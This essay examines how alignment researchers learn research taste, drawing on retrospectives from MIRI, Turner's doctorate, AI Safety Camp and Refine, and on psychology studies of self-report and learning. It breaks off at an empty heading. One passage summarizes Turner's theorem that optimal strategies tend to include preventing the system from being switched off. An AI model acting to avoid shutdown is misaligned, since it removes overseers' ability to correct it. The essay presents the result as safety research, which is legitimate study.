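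Part of the disagreement may come from when each person was there. Barnett noticed a big change around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began learning specific research methods. Gillen was especially grateful for the last few months, when Soares showed them where their research was going wrong and how to recognize similar mistakes. Kwa was working only quarter-time by then, and Gillen had missed the first eight months, so Kwa and Gillen could both be describing their own experience accurately.

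Barnett got the impression that Soares thought the project's goal had always been to understand cognition, but Barnett did not remember it that way. He thought the team had lost several months on ideas that Soares didn't find promising. He suspected that Soares might have left the direction open to test the team's research taste. Barnett considered that partly fair, but thought Soares should have told them.

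After skimming the dialogue, Soares recalled in a comment that he had been happy to fund the team but reluctant to give it much of his time, and that Hebbar had persuaded him to offer occasional attention. He thought this explained much of what otherwise looked like avoidable mistakes.

Kwa and Soares also both described their discussions about side projects. Kwa had asked Soares which concrete research he would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with understandable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to study how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. Soares remembered saying that he didn't see how such a project would help, but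 that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn from it.

Kwa and Soares mostly agree about what Soares thought of the projects, but Kwa seems to have mistaken Soares's permission for approval. A reader of Kwa's account might conclude that mentors should speak up when they doubt a project, while a reader of Soares's might conclude that trainees should not treat a mentor's permission as a recommendation. Either conclusion would be reasonable, but someone who had read only one account would probably not think of both.

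These accounts are better evidence than four separate testimonials, but they are not independent. Gillen said he wanted to push back on Kwa's account, and Barnett described his own view as between theirs. Both might have emphasized different things if they had written before reading Kwa's account.

### Turner's doubts about impact measures

Turner's research looked much more successful from the outside. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022), he reviewed the last four years of his doctorate and listed what he considered his mistakes. He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier than I did".

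An impact measure is a penalty for causing large side effects. It is hard to tell an AI system everything people care about, so the hope was to discourage drastic actions in general. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of other goals, which can be random, and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them:

adjusted reward = task reward − weight × average change in ability to achieve the other goals

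The change is relative to doing nothing. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points by taking a short route on which it breaks a vase, or 8 by taking a longer route on which it breaks nothing. If breaking the vase changes the robot's ability to achieve the other goals by 0.5 on average, and the penalty weight is 10, the short route earns 10 − 5 = 5. The robot does better on the long route, even though nobody told it that vases matter. Turner showed that the method worked in small grid worlds and later in larger, more chaotic simulations.

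However, the formula determines which behavior earns more reward, not what a trained system will learn to do in general. If every vase in training stands on a shelf, the robot might learn to avoid breaking vases or just to stay away from shelves. Both behaviors earn the same reward until someone puts a vase on the floor. Turner explained in a comment on his essay that his method, like any other based on choosing a reward, depends on knowing how rewards shape what a system learns. Researchers who knew that could probably solve much of alignment directly, without needing to limit impact.

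He also objected that people would probably want a very capable AI system to do something important, which usually means having a large impact, and that the penalty would make systems less competitive. Another commenter replied that the method was still useful because it could make some systems safer. Turner had applied a much higher standard when he called it pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence, so he and the commenter could agree on how the method works and still disagree on whether studying it was a mistake.

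Turner's work on power-seeking had a clearer result. He proved that in many simulated environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which includes not letting anyone switch the system off. When a commenter asked why he wished he had stopped sooner, Turner suggested imagining a future in which people had solved alignment and would not have done so without this work, which he found implausible. The commenter disagreed, and had often used Turner's paper to explain the problem to researchers at DeepMind. Turner admitted that this kind of test can make a useful line of research look trivial.

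In 2022, Turner regretted that his power-seeking theorems wouldn't matter enough. By October 2024, he thought the papers wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal and could mislead people about how trained systems behave. He sometimes imagined retracting one of them. He drew different lessons from the same work partly because his beliefs had changed in between.

### What made Turner notice

In 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that Turner put together a complete picture of the alignment problem, which was good advice that Turner didn't act on until much later. The suggestion made him uncomfortable, and he told himself that it would be better to read more papers first. He now calls that a rationalization. Proving theorems about well-defined problems felt good, and he kept doing it whether or not the theorems were useful.

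Turner says he recognized the mistake in spring 2022 because of Quintin Pope, who was developing a new approach to alignment. Pope asked, among other things, why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves (directly stimulate their own brains' reward systems). People could hardly have evolved a specific aversion to something their ancestors never encountered, so their other values must somehow lead them to avoid it. Within a few days, Turner thought Pope was broadly right. He gave the idea about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment and decided to promote it, although he expected to end up looking a little silly.

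Turner changed direction after finding something that seemed better, and failure doesn't seem to have been the reason. His papers had earned two spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and he could have continued. He noticed that he had become more pessimistic about other approaches, even though his new ideas didn't seem to give him any specific objections to them. He suspected that he had needed another source of hope before he could admit his doubts. In a later comment he added a second explanation, that his new understanding had shown him that a common way of dividing up the alignment problem didn't make sense.

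Turner also credited some of his sudden improvement to an online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He was struck by a character who notices when he has the same thought two or three times and stops to ask why. That spring, Turner had also felt the dangers of AI more vividly, and he was about to finish his doctorate. One commenter thought that many of the social mistakes on Turner's list, such as deferring to other people, were normal and mostly sensible for a student, who is usually the one mistaken when something seems confusing. On this view, Turner changed because he had become an experienced researcher.

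If he could start again, Turner would build an overall picture early, before he felt ready, and admit what he didn't understand. Filan had already recommended this, so knowing about the habit was evidently not enough to make him adopt it. Turner also recommends asking for concrete examples. Someone who says that a method will "faithfully reproduce human judgments", for example, should explain what benefit that would bring and how. When he is stuck, Turner sometimes asks whether another minute on the same line of thought is worthwhile, and whether an easier question would be just as useful.

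### Hindsight and competing lessons

Kwa and Turner knew how their projects had turned out when they explained what they should have noticed, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The same difficulty appears in a dispute about a project at Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit that had tried to make a model reliable by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. In one of the forum comments collected in *Dan H*, Dan H called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising" because machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defenses without success. Another commenter thought the project's goals had seemed about right in advance, ambitious but feasible.

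Dan H's argument uses information that was available before the project began, so it isn't only hindsight. But he said attempts with text models were a better comparison than the general record, and people can disagree about which past projects are similar enough to count. Both commenters already knew the result, so predictions from before the project would be better evidence of whose judgment was right.

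Some people try to judge a decision separately from its result. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a decision to work on mechanistic interpretability after getting little done at MATS. That didn't go very well either, but the post still endorses how the decision was made, given what was known then. Turner, by contrast, criticized choices that had led to successful papers. Neither called a decision good simply because it had worked out, which makes their accounts more credible, though they could still be wrong about what they knew at the time.

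Kwa defended his preference for experiments partly with examples from history. He suggested that physicists could easily have discovered relativity with better data, and that experiments had revealed the structure of DNA after theory had got stuck. A commenter called aysja replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in 1944 that genetic material would have a stable but non-repeating structure, which helped guide the search. Kwa added a note saying that the comment had changed his mind about relativity, and recommended it for its context on DNA. He still went on to do mostly empirical research. The historical examples may have mattered less to him than the year he had just spent without clear results.

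### Changes in their later work

A reported lesson is easier to believe if the person then works differently, and Kwa's account meets this standard fairly well. He noticed the shortage of concrete problems around March 2023 and cut his hours at MIRI because of it. In May, according to the list of posts on his forum profile, *Thomas Kwa*, he published mathematical work on what happens when a system pursues a flawed measure of what people want. He had begun to act on his doubts months before he explained them to his interviewers.

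Kwa's later projects match what he said in the dialogue he would look for next. The research non-profit FAR.AI lists two of his 2024 papers on its *Thomas Kwa* page. One introduces InterpBench, a collection of small models whose inner workings the researchers already know. Anyone with a new method for explaining neural networks can try it on these models and check whether the explanation is right, which is the kind of feedback Kwa had lacked at MIRI. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa* page, he did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

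In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa's notes on that work include a worry about whether a measurement means what it seems to. If 2% of the tasks in a test are broken, even a perfect model will score only 98%, so no model will appear able to do tasks of any length with 99% reliability.

Kwa's later work is good evidence that he meant what he said and acted on it. It is weaker evidence that failure caused the change, since interpretability was growing quickly and offered many more jobs and projects than theoretical work at MIRI. It also doesn't show that his judgment improved. Gillen planned to stay with the vague problems after the same project, and if he had, his later work would have matched his own lesson just as well.

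Turner also changed direction, but the timing is harder to interpret. He stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking in June 2022, when his doctorate ended. By then he had spent several months developing "shard theory" with Pope, the idea that people and AI systems have many separate goals that different situations activate. He was already committed to this new project when he wrote that he should have left the old ones sooner, so the lesson could partly be a justification for switching.

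At the end of 2022, Turner left shard theory for experiments. He gave three reasons, none of which was the main lesson of his essay: AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, he was tired of arguing online, and another researcher had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. He then spent almost two years on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with them. From November 2024 to September 2025, Turner worked on training models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion or wording designed to get around the model's safety training.

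Turner spent four years on impact measures, less than one on shard theory and less than two on steering vectors. This could mean that he learned to stop earlier. But experiments also give results much faster than theorems about future AI systems, so he may have had more opportunities to notice that it was time to move on.

### Accounts that nobody writes

Kwa, Gillen, Barnett and Hebbar all still wanted to work on reducing risks from AI when they described the project. The other two team members, James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen, did not take part in the dialogue. People who left the field altogether give such accounts even less often, since they have little reason to explain to other researchers how to choose projects.

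This can make a lesson look much better than it is. Suppose 100 researchers switch from theory to experiments after a failed project. The switch works for 30 of them, and ten of those write about it. It doesn't work for the other 70, most of whom leave the field, and only one of them writes about it. Readers will find eleven accounts, ten of which recommend switching, even though it helped only 30 of the 100.

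In *Possible post on suspicious multidimensional pessimism*, Kwa said he had opinions about Soares's research taste but probably wouldn't write them up unless someone asked, because it seemed annoying. After the MIRI project ended, he wanted to write about it but couldn't get started. Bird Concept and Raemon each spent several hours helping him, and he thought he might not have written the account without them. Kwa was still in the field, knew what he wanted to discuss and had two people offering to interview him. Someone who had taken a job elsewhere after a similar year would probably have had none of these advantages.

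## Learning from peers in AI Safety Camp and Refine

Many MATS participants considered their peers one of the best parts of the program, but Kwa's team at MIRI worked together for months before an outsider pointed out its main problems. Whether peers improve each other's research judgment probably depends on what they do for each other. They can object to an idea, explain a research agenda that someone hasn't considered, make it easier to keep working, or become contacts for later projects. Only the first two directly help someone choose what to research. AI Safety Camp and Refine offer some evidence on all four, because neither program was built around pairing each participant with a specialist mentor.

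### How participants spent their time

Linda Linsefors had the idea for AI Safety Camp while looking for people to do alignment research with. Linsefors and a co-author (2018) described the first camp, which took place on Gran Canaria that April. Participants proposed topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. They prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days working together. The camp had no teachers, though some teams received comments on their proposals from senior researchers. Many of the researchers the organizers contacted were slow to reply.

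Most feedback therefore came from other participants. Teams presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. In between, the organizers scheduled "research ducking" and "Hamming circles". In research ducking, one person presumably explains a problem aloud to a partner. In Hamming circles, people from different teams discuss what is holding them up. A few participants found these sessions surprisingly useful. But the sessions took time that teams wanted for research, so the organizers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening.

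For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed an unstated number of participants and mentors from later camps. Teams did about a hundred hours of work and made their own decisions, while most mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. The format then changed, with mentors choosing the topics for the 2022 online camp and each team having a research lead from 2023. So someone in a recent camp may have joined another person's project, as many people do at MATS.

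Adam Shimi took part in one camp and helped organize another before running Refine at the company Conjecture from August to October 2022. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that mentors pass on their assumptions about what the alignment problem is, which makes it hard for newcomers to see very different approaches. He wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically new agendas. The five participants, including Linsefors, were to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and ways of reasoning about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas.

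A participant would propose an idea and discuss its assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If they saw no good way to improve it, the participant wrote it up and started another. Otherwise, the participant continued with the questions the discussion raised. Shimi called himself a "generalist mentor", so Refine was not purely a peer program. It tested whether people could develop their own ideas with a critic who had no research agenda for them to join.

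### Objections to ideas

The most direct comment about criticism among peers comes from a participant in the second AI Safety Camp, held near Prague in October 2018, who liked their team but wrote that "we did not criticize each other's work enough." AI Safety Camp compiled this and other replies from feedback forms filled out by 21 of the 27 participants. People who get along and have only ten days may not want to hear on the sixth day that their project has a serious flaw. Another participant had hoped for more support from senior researchers, although one team received detailed feedback from three advisers.

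Many teams also had few people who could object. According to AI Safety Camp's figures, the Prague camp had 10 teams for 27 people. The 2021 online camp had 12 teams for 22 participants, fewer than two per team unless outside collaborators joined.

A larger team helps only if its members notice different things. Suppose each of four teammates has a 70% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they miss it independently, the chance that all four miss it is 24%. If they all learned about alignment from the same introductory readings and share one blind spot, the chance could stay close to 70%. Shimi found that Refine had this problem because he had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, which attracted people who were alike in many ways.

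One Prague participant drew a specific lesson about choosing research. Some teams had only named an area that interested them, and this participant wanted the organizers to make every team write down a research question before anyone joined. With a clear question, a team could quickly tell which papers to skip and whether it was attempting too much. The participant could apply this lesson to any later project, but it seems to have come from seeing how teams chose their topics, and the participant doesn't mention anyone raising an objection.

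At Refine, much of the criticism came from Shimi. In his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he wrote that participants had become more productive, some at writing and others at iterating on ideas. Iterating on ideas is close to what MATS asked about when it measured research taste, but this is Shimi's own assessment and may mean only that participants worked faster. He also thought he should have organized more criticism early on. If he ran Refine again, he would start by finding as many holes as possible in participants' understanding of alignment and by surveying existing research. He expected mentors would then need much less effort to connect participants' ideas to the problem.

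### Exposure to other research agendas

Chin Ze Shen, a Refine participant, says in *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (2022) that posts about particular proposals had been confusing because their authors took so much for granted. Talking to many people, especially during Refine, cleared up much of this confusion, and Chin wrote the guide to explain the background.

Some early research assumed that an AI system would become powerful by rewriting its own source code, while much later work assumes that it will come from scaling up existing machine learning methods. A reader who doesn't know this may dismiss a good paper for failing to solve a problem it wasn't meant to solve. Knowing a paper's assumptions should therefore help a researcher judge whether to build on it. However, Chin describes understanding the field and doesn't mention choosing or dropping a project as a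 result.

A Prague participant came closer to reporting better judgment about what to research. Asked on the form about a possible future camp, they were open to a new project because their view of what they should work on had "improved a lot since the topics were chosen." But they don't say what caused the improvement. It could have been other teams' work, a teammate's arguments, or several weeks of reading about a topic that turned out to be a poor fit.

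Other participants had trouble learning what the rest of the camp was doing. One listed not understanding everyone's work among the worst parts, and another realized afterward that talking to other teams more might have given them some insights. Of the sixteen people who answered a question about the best moment or insight of the camp, six mentioned conversations or group discussions, though none named an idea they had adopted or given up because of one.

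Several of the people Steiner interviewed left excited about ideas that had little to do with their camp project. Steiner pointed out that it is hard to credit the camp with this, because participants were already becoming more involved in alignment. He also found that people often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them.

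In a comment on Steiner's post, a novelist who took part in the 2022 camp said he now felt he knew much less about alignment than he had thought at the start, which he considered a sure sign that he had learned a lot. He may well be right, although he might have rated his knowledge lower at the end than at the start, as a few people at MATS did.

Several alignment researchers told Shimi that Refine participants had a deep understanding of the alignment problem by the end. But by his own description, two of the five participants had been deeply involved in the field beforehand, and he reports no comparable assessment from August. Some researchers also gave negative feedback, but Shimi put more weight on the praise because people in the field are usually critical. That is reasonable if they rarely praise anyone, but it would help to know how many of the comments were negative. Five established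 researchers had agreed to evaluate at least some of the participants' work, but the retrospective doesn't give their individual verdicts.

### Motivation

Participants often said their peers made them want to work. All 20 people at the first camp returned a feedback form. According to Linsefors and her co-author, at least two participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. In Prague, one person wrote that the others' motivation had been contagious, and another called the camp one of the most productive ten days of their life.

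People can usually tell when having company makes it easier to work, so these reports are more believable than claims about what improved their judgment. Motivation may also improve judgment indirectly, since someone who keeps going makes more research decisions and sees more results. But motivation can just as easily keep a team working on a bad question.

*Refine: What Helped Me Write More* lists nine things that its author, a participant, said had increased their output. Two were writing with other people and knowing people who seemed excited to read the result. The author noticed a big difference between Conjecture's London office, where many people were interested in alignment, and home, where nobody else was. Writing together often failed when the writers' goals and tastes differed too much. All nine things concern how much the author wrote. One of them, lowering expectations, probably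 does help people write more but could make the research better or worse.

Peers could also be discouraging. One person in Prague felt bad because others seemed to have achieved more, and another felt guilty that their team worked less well than the rest. Someone who has just watched four impressive presentations might abandon a slow but promising project for one that will look better by the last day. Nobody reported doing this, but the form had no question about it.

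### Contacts for later work

From the fourth camp on, AI Safety Camp asked participants how likely they were to contact other people from the camp for help. The seventh camp, a small one for invited researchers, had no feedback form. The other averages, apparently on a five-point scale, are:

| Camp | Participants who joined | Forms returned | Would contact a teammate | Would contact someone from another team |
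|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2020) | 24 | 19 | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| 5 (2021) | 22 | 19, one from an outside collaborator | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 (2022) | 45 | 19 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| 8 (2023) | 65, plus research leads | 34 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| 9 (2024) | 122 | 44 | 4.11 | 2.50 |

As the camps grew, participants remained willing to ask their teammates for help but became less willing to ask anyone else, so a large cohort doesn't necessarily give each person a large group of critics. Their willingness to ask teammates is encouraging, since having an old teammate review a plan may prevent a bad experiment years later. But participants were only reporting what they intended to do, and those who responded to the survey may have liked their teams more than those who didn't. In the ninth camp, only 36% of participants responded.

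The other published results are about careers. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal from early 2024, the organizers quoted a preliminary estimate from an impact assessment they had commissioned from Arb Research that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. A later appeal on the funding site Manifund credits the camp with 43 jobs in AI safety and says that alumni founded ten organizations. These figures don't show whether anyone became better at choosing research.

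### What a comparison with mentored programs can show

Steiner was surprised by how little participants valued their mentors. This is only weak evidence that peers can replace a mentor, because most of these mentors put in little time. MATS participants also tended to get less from mentors who were rarely available.

The programs also admitted different people and gave them different amounts of practice. In 2023, AI Safety Camp accepted 81 of 219 applicants (37%) for its teams, while MATS admitted 15% of applicants to its summer training. Eight weeks of full-time work at MATS come to at least 320 hours, about three times Steiner's figure for the camp. If MATS participants turned out to have better judgment, the reason could be selection, practice, mentoring or some combination. But none of the average ratings that AI Safety Camp compiled measures research judgment, so they can't be used to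 compare the participants' judgment.

Comparing two camps avoids some of these problems. Participants proposed the topics in 2021, and mentors chose them in 2022. The average rating for mentors and feedback rose from 3.58 to 4.11, and satisfaction with one's own productivity rose from 3.32 to 3.53. But applications also increased from 39 to 229, so the organizers could be more selective, and the share of participants who returned the form fell from about 80% to 42%. If the 26 people who didn't reply in 2022 had given mentors an average of 3.2, the improvement in that rating would have disappeared. Steiner expected mentors to choose better topics but wondered whether participants would be less engaged. Participants would also get less practice at choosing a topic.

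Refine is even harder to compare with MATS because Shimi judged it by a different standard. By the end, two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to build more skills first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five, though MATS would presumably have counted the first two participants as successes.

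The result doesn't refute his theory that mentors limit originality. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which seems generous for three months, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. All five said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but they weren't comparing it with a mentored version of the program.

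Shimi reported that he came to distrust the goal of creating new researchers with new agendas, because it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to whoever came next. He decided to work on that question with his own team at Conjecture and planned no second cohort. He didn't attribute this change to the participants' criticism. Refine had missed its target, but he might have stopped even if one of the five had succeeded, because he thought MATS and other programs now covered much of what had been missing when he conceived Refine.

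## How far people can report what changed their judgment

Shimi explained why he ended Refine, and most of the participants quoted so far explained what had helped them. Readers can't check these explanations, because nobody knows what caused the change. Psychologists get around this by varying one thing at random, measuring its effect, and then asking people what influenced them.

### Plausible causes and actual ones

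Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people often can't observe what influences their thinking. When asked for a reason, they name something that seems likely to have influenced them.

In one of these experiments, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people couldn't find it until Maier casually set a cord in motion, after which they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even when he kept asking. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew didn't help. All of these people said that the twirling weight had helped and that the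 swinging cord had not.

The same thing could easily happen in a research program. A mentor's passing question might redirect a participant's project, but the participant might credit an hour-long planning session instead.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. People also made the opposite mistake. When some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, the noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

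People are sometimes right about what changed their judgment, but they may not have observed the cause. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected them. When they judged her intelligence, their answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who had not read the file and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on both judgments. Their guesses about intelligence had a correlation of 0.98. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, so the women could have given the right answer without observing their own thinking.

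Critics later reanalyzed this experiment and found evidence that the women had some access to their own reasoning, so the strong version of the claim is disputed. The comparison with outsiders is still useful, and MATS could make it by asking people who have never attended what they think would most improve their research taste. If their answers matched those of participants, the participants' answers could still be correct, but they would add little to what people already believed about mentors and peers.

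The findings of these experiments don't apply directly to a three-month project. Most of the experiments tested minor influences on a single quick response, and Nisbett and Wilson chose theirs partly because they expected people to make mistakes. A mentor someone meets every week is much harder to overlook than the position of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the true cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. A helpful mentor meets the first two conditions but not the third, because peers, managers and practice are also plausible causes. Participants are therefore probably right more often about whether a mentor helped than about how much of the change the mentor caused.

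Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the influence of their surroundings, things that didn't happen, and small causes of large effects. A participant may have learned to drop bad ideas because nobody in the office treated dropping one as a failure, but the absence of that reaction is hard to notice. Someone whose choice of projects has greatly improved may look for an equally large cause, such as a painful year, even if a short conversation did more.

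### Recent thoughts and later explanations

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that these failures came mostly from when and how psychologists had asked. People can report a thought fairly well if they paid attention to it and it is still in short-term memory. Later they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, so their reports are less complete and they may fill the gaps by guessing. If they never paid attention to something, they can only guess.

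There is good evidence that people can state the rule they are following. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fit the placement on all but two of 1,962 trials. The experiment doesn't show whether people could also report what had led them to adopt the rule. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that, in Maier's results, everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out had experienced the solution as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate step to remember.

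They also objected to some of the questions. In another experiment Nisbett had worked on, a researcher told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. Each person had been in only one of the experiment's conditions, so they had no memory of how they would have behaved in the other. Asking participants why their judgment improved raises the same difficulty. A participant may remember that her mentor noticed duplicates in her dataset and that she then rewrote her test, but she can't remember what she would have done without him.

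The wording of the question also matters, because people asked whether they used a particular intermediate goal to solve a problem can say yes without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if they mention the goal unprompted while describing what they did. MATS prompted its participants in the same way when it asked how much it had improved their ability to direct their research.

Ericsson and Simon preferred questions about particular events. In one example they gave, an investigator asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time they had felt disoriented, then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt just before. A program could similarly ask participants about the last idea they dropped and what happened that day.

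Retrospectives are mostly the weaker kind of report. People who answer a survey or write an essay after a program have to summarize hundreds of decisions, most of which they no longer remember in detail. A note written an hour after dropping an idea is much closer to what Ericsson and Simon had in mind. But even prompt reports can be wrong. When other researchers later tested people on four tasks, the accounts people gave afterward contained a lot of forgetting or fabrication on all four. Thinking aloud while working avoided some of this but changed people's accuracy on two of the tasks. A research log might also change the decisions it records, although someone trying to improve their judgment might welcome that.

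Practice can also make research taste harder to report. Ericsson and Simon explain that as people practice a task, its steps become automatic and they can no longer report them. A researcher who is very good at spotting bad experiments may see that an experiment is bad without being able to say how they can tell. This fits Wentworth's view that much of what good researchers know is hard for them to explain. Participants who are still learning may therefore give the clearest explanations of their judgment, and a vague answer from someone experienced doesn't mean that they learned little.

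### Ratings by a standard that changes

Even someone who makes no claim about causes may be wrong about how much they improved. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes a case from the 1970s, when George Howard and his colleagues evaluated a communication workshop for the US Air Force that was supposed to make people less dogmatic. Participants' ratings of themselves before and after the workshop suggested that they had become more dogmatic. In interviews, they explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

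Howard's team repeated the evaluation with two groups. The first group rated themselves before and after, and again showed no improvement. The second group rated themselves only at the end, both as they were then and as they recalled being at the start. In that group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. Howard called the change in people's standards a response shift.

Suppose a participant in a research program rates her taste at 6 out of 10 in January and again in March. In March she also lowers her January rating to 4, because she hadn't realized then how many of her ideas had obvious flaws. Her March rating shows a gain of two points over the revised January rating but none over the original.

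The second result seems more trustworthy because she gave both ratings by the same standard. But she has to remember January accurately, and she may assume that three months of hard work must have made her better. Suppose a perfect judge would have given her a 4 in January and a 5 in March. She overrated herself by two points in January but, having become stricter, by only one in March, so she gave herself a 6 both times. By her March standard, she should have given her January self a 5, but she gave it a 4 because she expected to have improved. Her true gain was one point, but the first method shows no gain and the second shows a gain of two.

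Howard had some evidence that ratings people make looking back are often more accurate than ratings made before and after. Before and after a semester-long course on helping skills, students each interviewed a volunteer client for half an hour. Judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The students' ratings also showed improvement when they looked back, but their before-and-after ratings showed none overall. The students could recall their original ratings almost exactly, so they had changed their minds about those ratings, not forgotten them.

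In another experiment, women trained in skills such as assertiveness later revised their initial self-ratings, while untrained women did not. The training may have changed the women's standards, or they may have revised their ratings because they expected to have improved. The researchers also scored the women's spoken responses to recorded situations before and after the training. Changes in these scores agreed better with the gains measured from the revised self-ratings than with those measured from the original ones, which gives some support to the first explanation.

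Memory can also make a change look too small. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students discussed busing children to integrate schools. One student in each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the others. Most supporters of busing came to oppose it. When asked what they had thought a week or two earlier, these students remembered having been, on average, opposed to it. No student said the discussion had changed their position. A participant who gradually adopts a mentor's views may similarly remember having always held them, and give the mentor too little credit.

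Howard recommended asking participants for a rating at the start, a rating at the end, and a second rating of their starting point, made in hindsight. MATS collected the first two in its winter 2023-24 program but did not report asking for the third. A large difference between the two ratings of the starting point would have indicated that either participants' standards or their memories had changed, and might have helped explain why some of the MATS ratings fell.

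MATS described five points on its taste scale in words, which probably reduced response shift. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* reports that explicitly worded scales reduced response shift but didn't eliminate it. It could still affect the MATS scale, where an 8 meant typically finding and pursuing fruitful directions. A participant who learns that an exciting result can be useless for safety will count fewer of her directions as fruitful, even if she now chooses better ones.

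Asking people to rate themselves at the start can affect their later ratings. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), which includes an experiment with 37 hospital employees, reports that when people rated themselves before communication training, this clearly affected how they rated themselves afterward and when looking back. A participant who remembers giving herself a 6 may not want to give herself a 5 after three months of work.

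Howard's findings probably apply fairly well to alignment programs. His semester-long course was about as long as a MATS project, and MATS participants also learn a skill that most of them have hardly seen an expert use. Their standards may shift even more, because they suddenly spend every day with stronger researchers. Howard's way of checking the ratings doesn't carry over, because judges can score a half-hour interview but would need to follow several projects to score someone's choice of research questions.

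### Feeling of learning and tested learning

A participant who keeps the same standard can still misjudge a particular experience, because how much people feel they learned can differ from how much they actually learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in introductory physics courses at Harvard. After 11 weeks of ordinary classes, the researchers randomly assigned half the students to a class where they worked on problems themselves and the other half to a polished lecture on the same material. The groups then switched for another class. Students scored higher on a test after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. On the test, for example, an average score after an active class would have been at about the 70th percentile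 after a lecture.

ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* summarizes three explanations from the researchers: a good lecture is easy to follow, beginners judge their own learning poorly, and students may not realize that struggling with a problem is part of learning.

Something similar could happen when a mentor explains clearly why an experiment won't work. The participant follows every step and leaves feeling that she understands research better. A week later, she spends two days confused by her own results, which feels like wasted time but may teach her more than the explanation did. If so, she would overrate the explanation relative to those two days when she filled out an exit survey.

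However, the less pleasant experience does not necessarily teach more. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes another randomized comparison in which students also switched between active sessions and lectures. These students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. This may be because they had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, and so could judge their own learning better. Many MATS participants are also well educated but have rarely had to choose a research question, so it is hard to know which group of students they resemble.

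Without a test, readers can't tell whether such feelings are accurate. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in courses with little group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. The first group may have learned more, or may only have felt that they did. Readers of exit surveys from research programs can't tell whether participants learned or only felt that they did, either.

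Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, studied a workshop a little closer to research training. They randomly assigned tutorial groups to two versions of it, and 39 students filled in a questionnaire afterward. Students either took part in an experiment and analyzed their own data, or heard about the experiment and analyzed existing data. Those who took part showed more knowledge and confidence but were not more satisfied, so comparing only satisfaction would have missed the difference. However, the workshops taught methods and statistics, which are easier to test than the choice of what to study.

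People's impressions can improve with experience. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. But physics students take exams during the semester, so they soon find out whether they understood the material. A MATS participant may not find out whether she chose a good project until long after the exit survey. In three months she can form a strong opinion about what taught her to choose, often before she has results to check it against.

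### Research skill scored by other people

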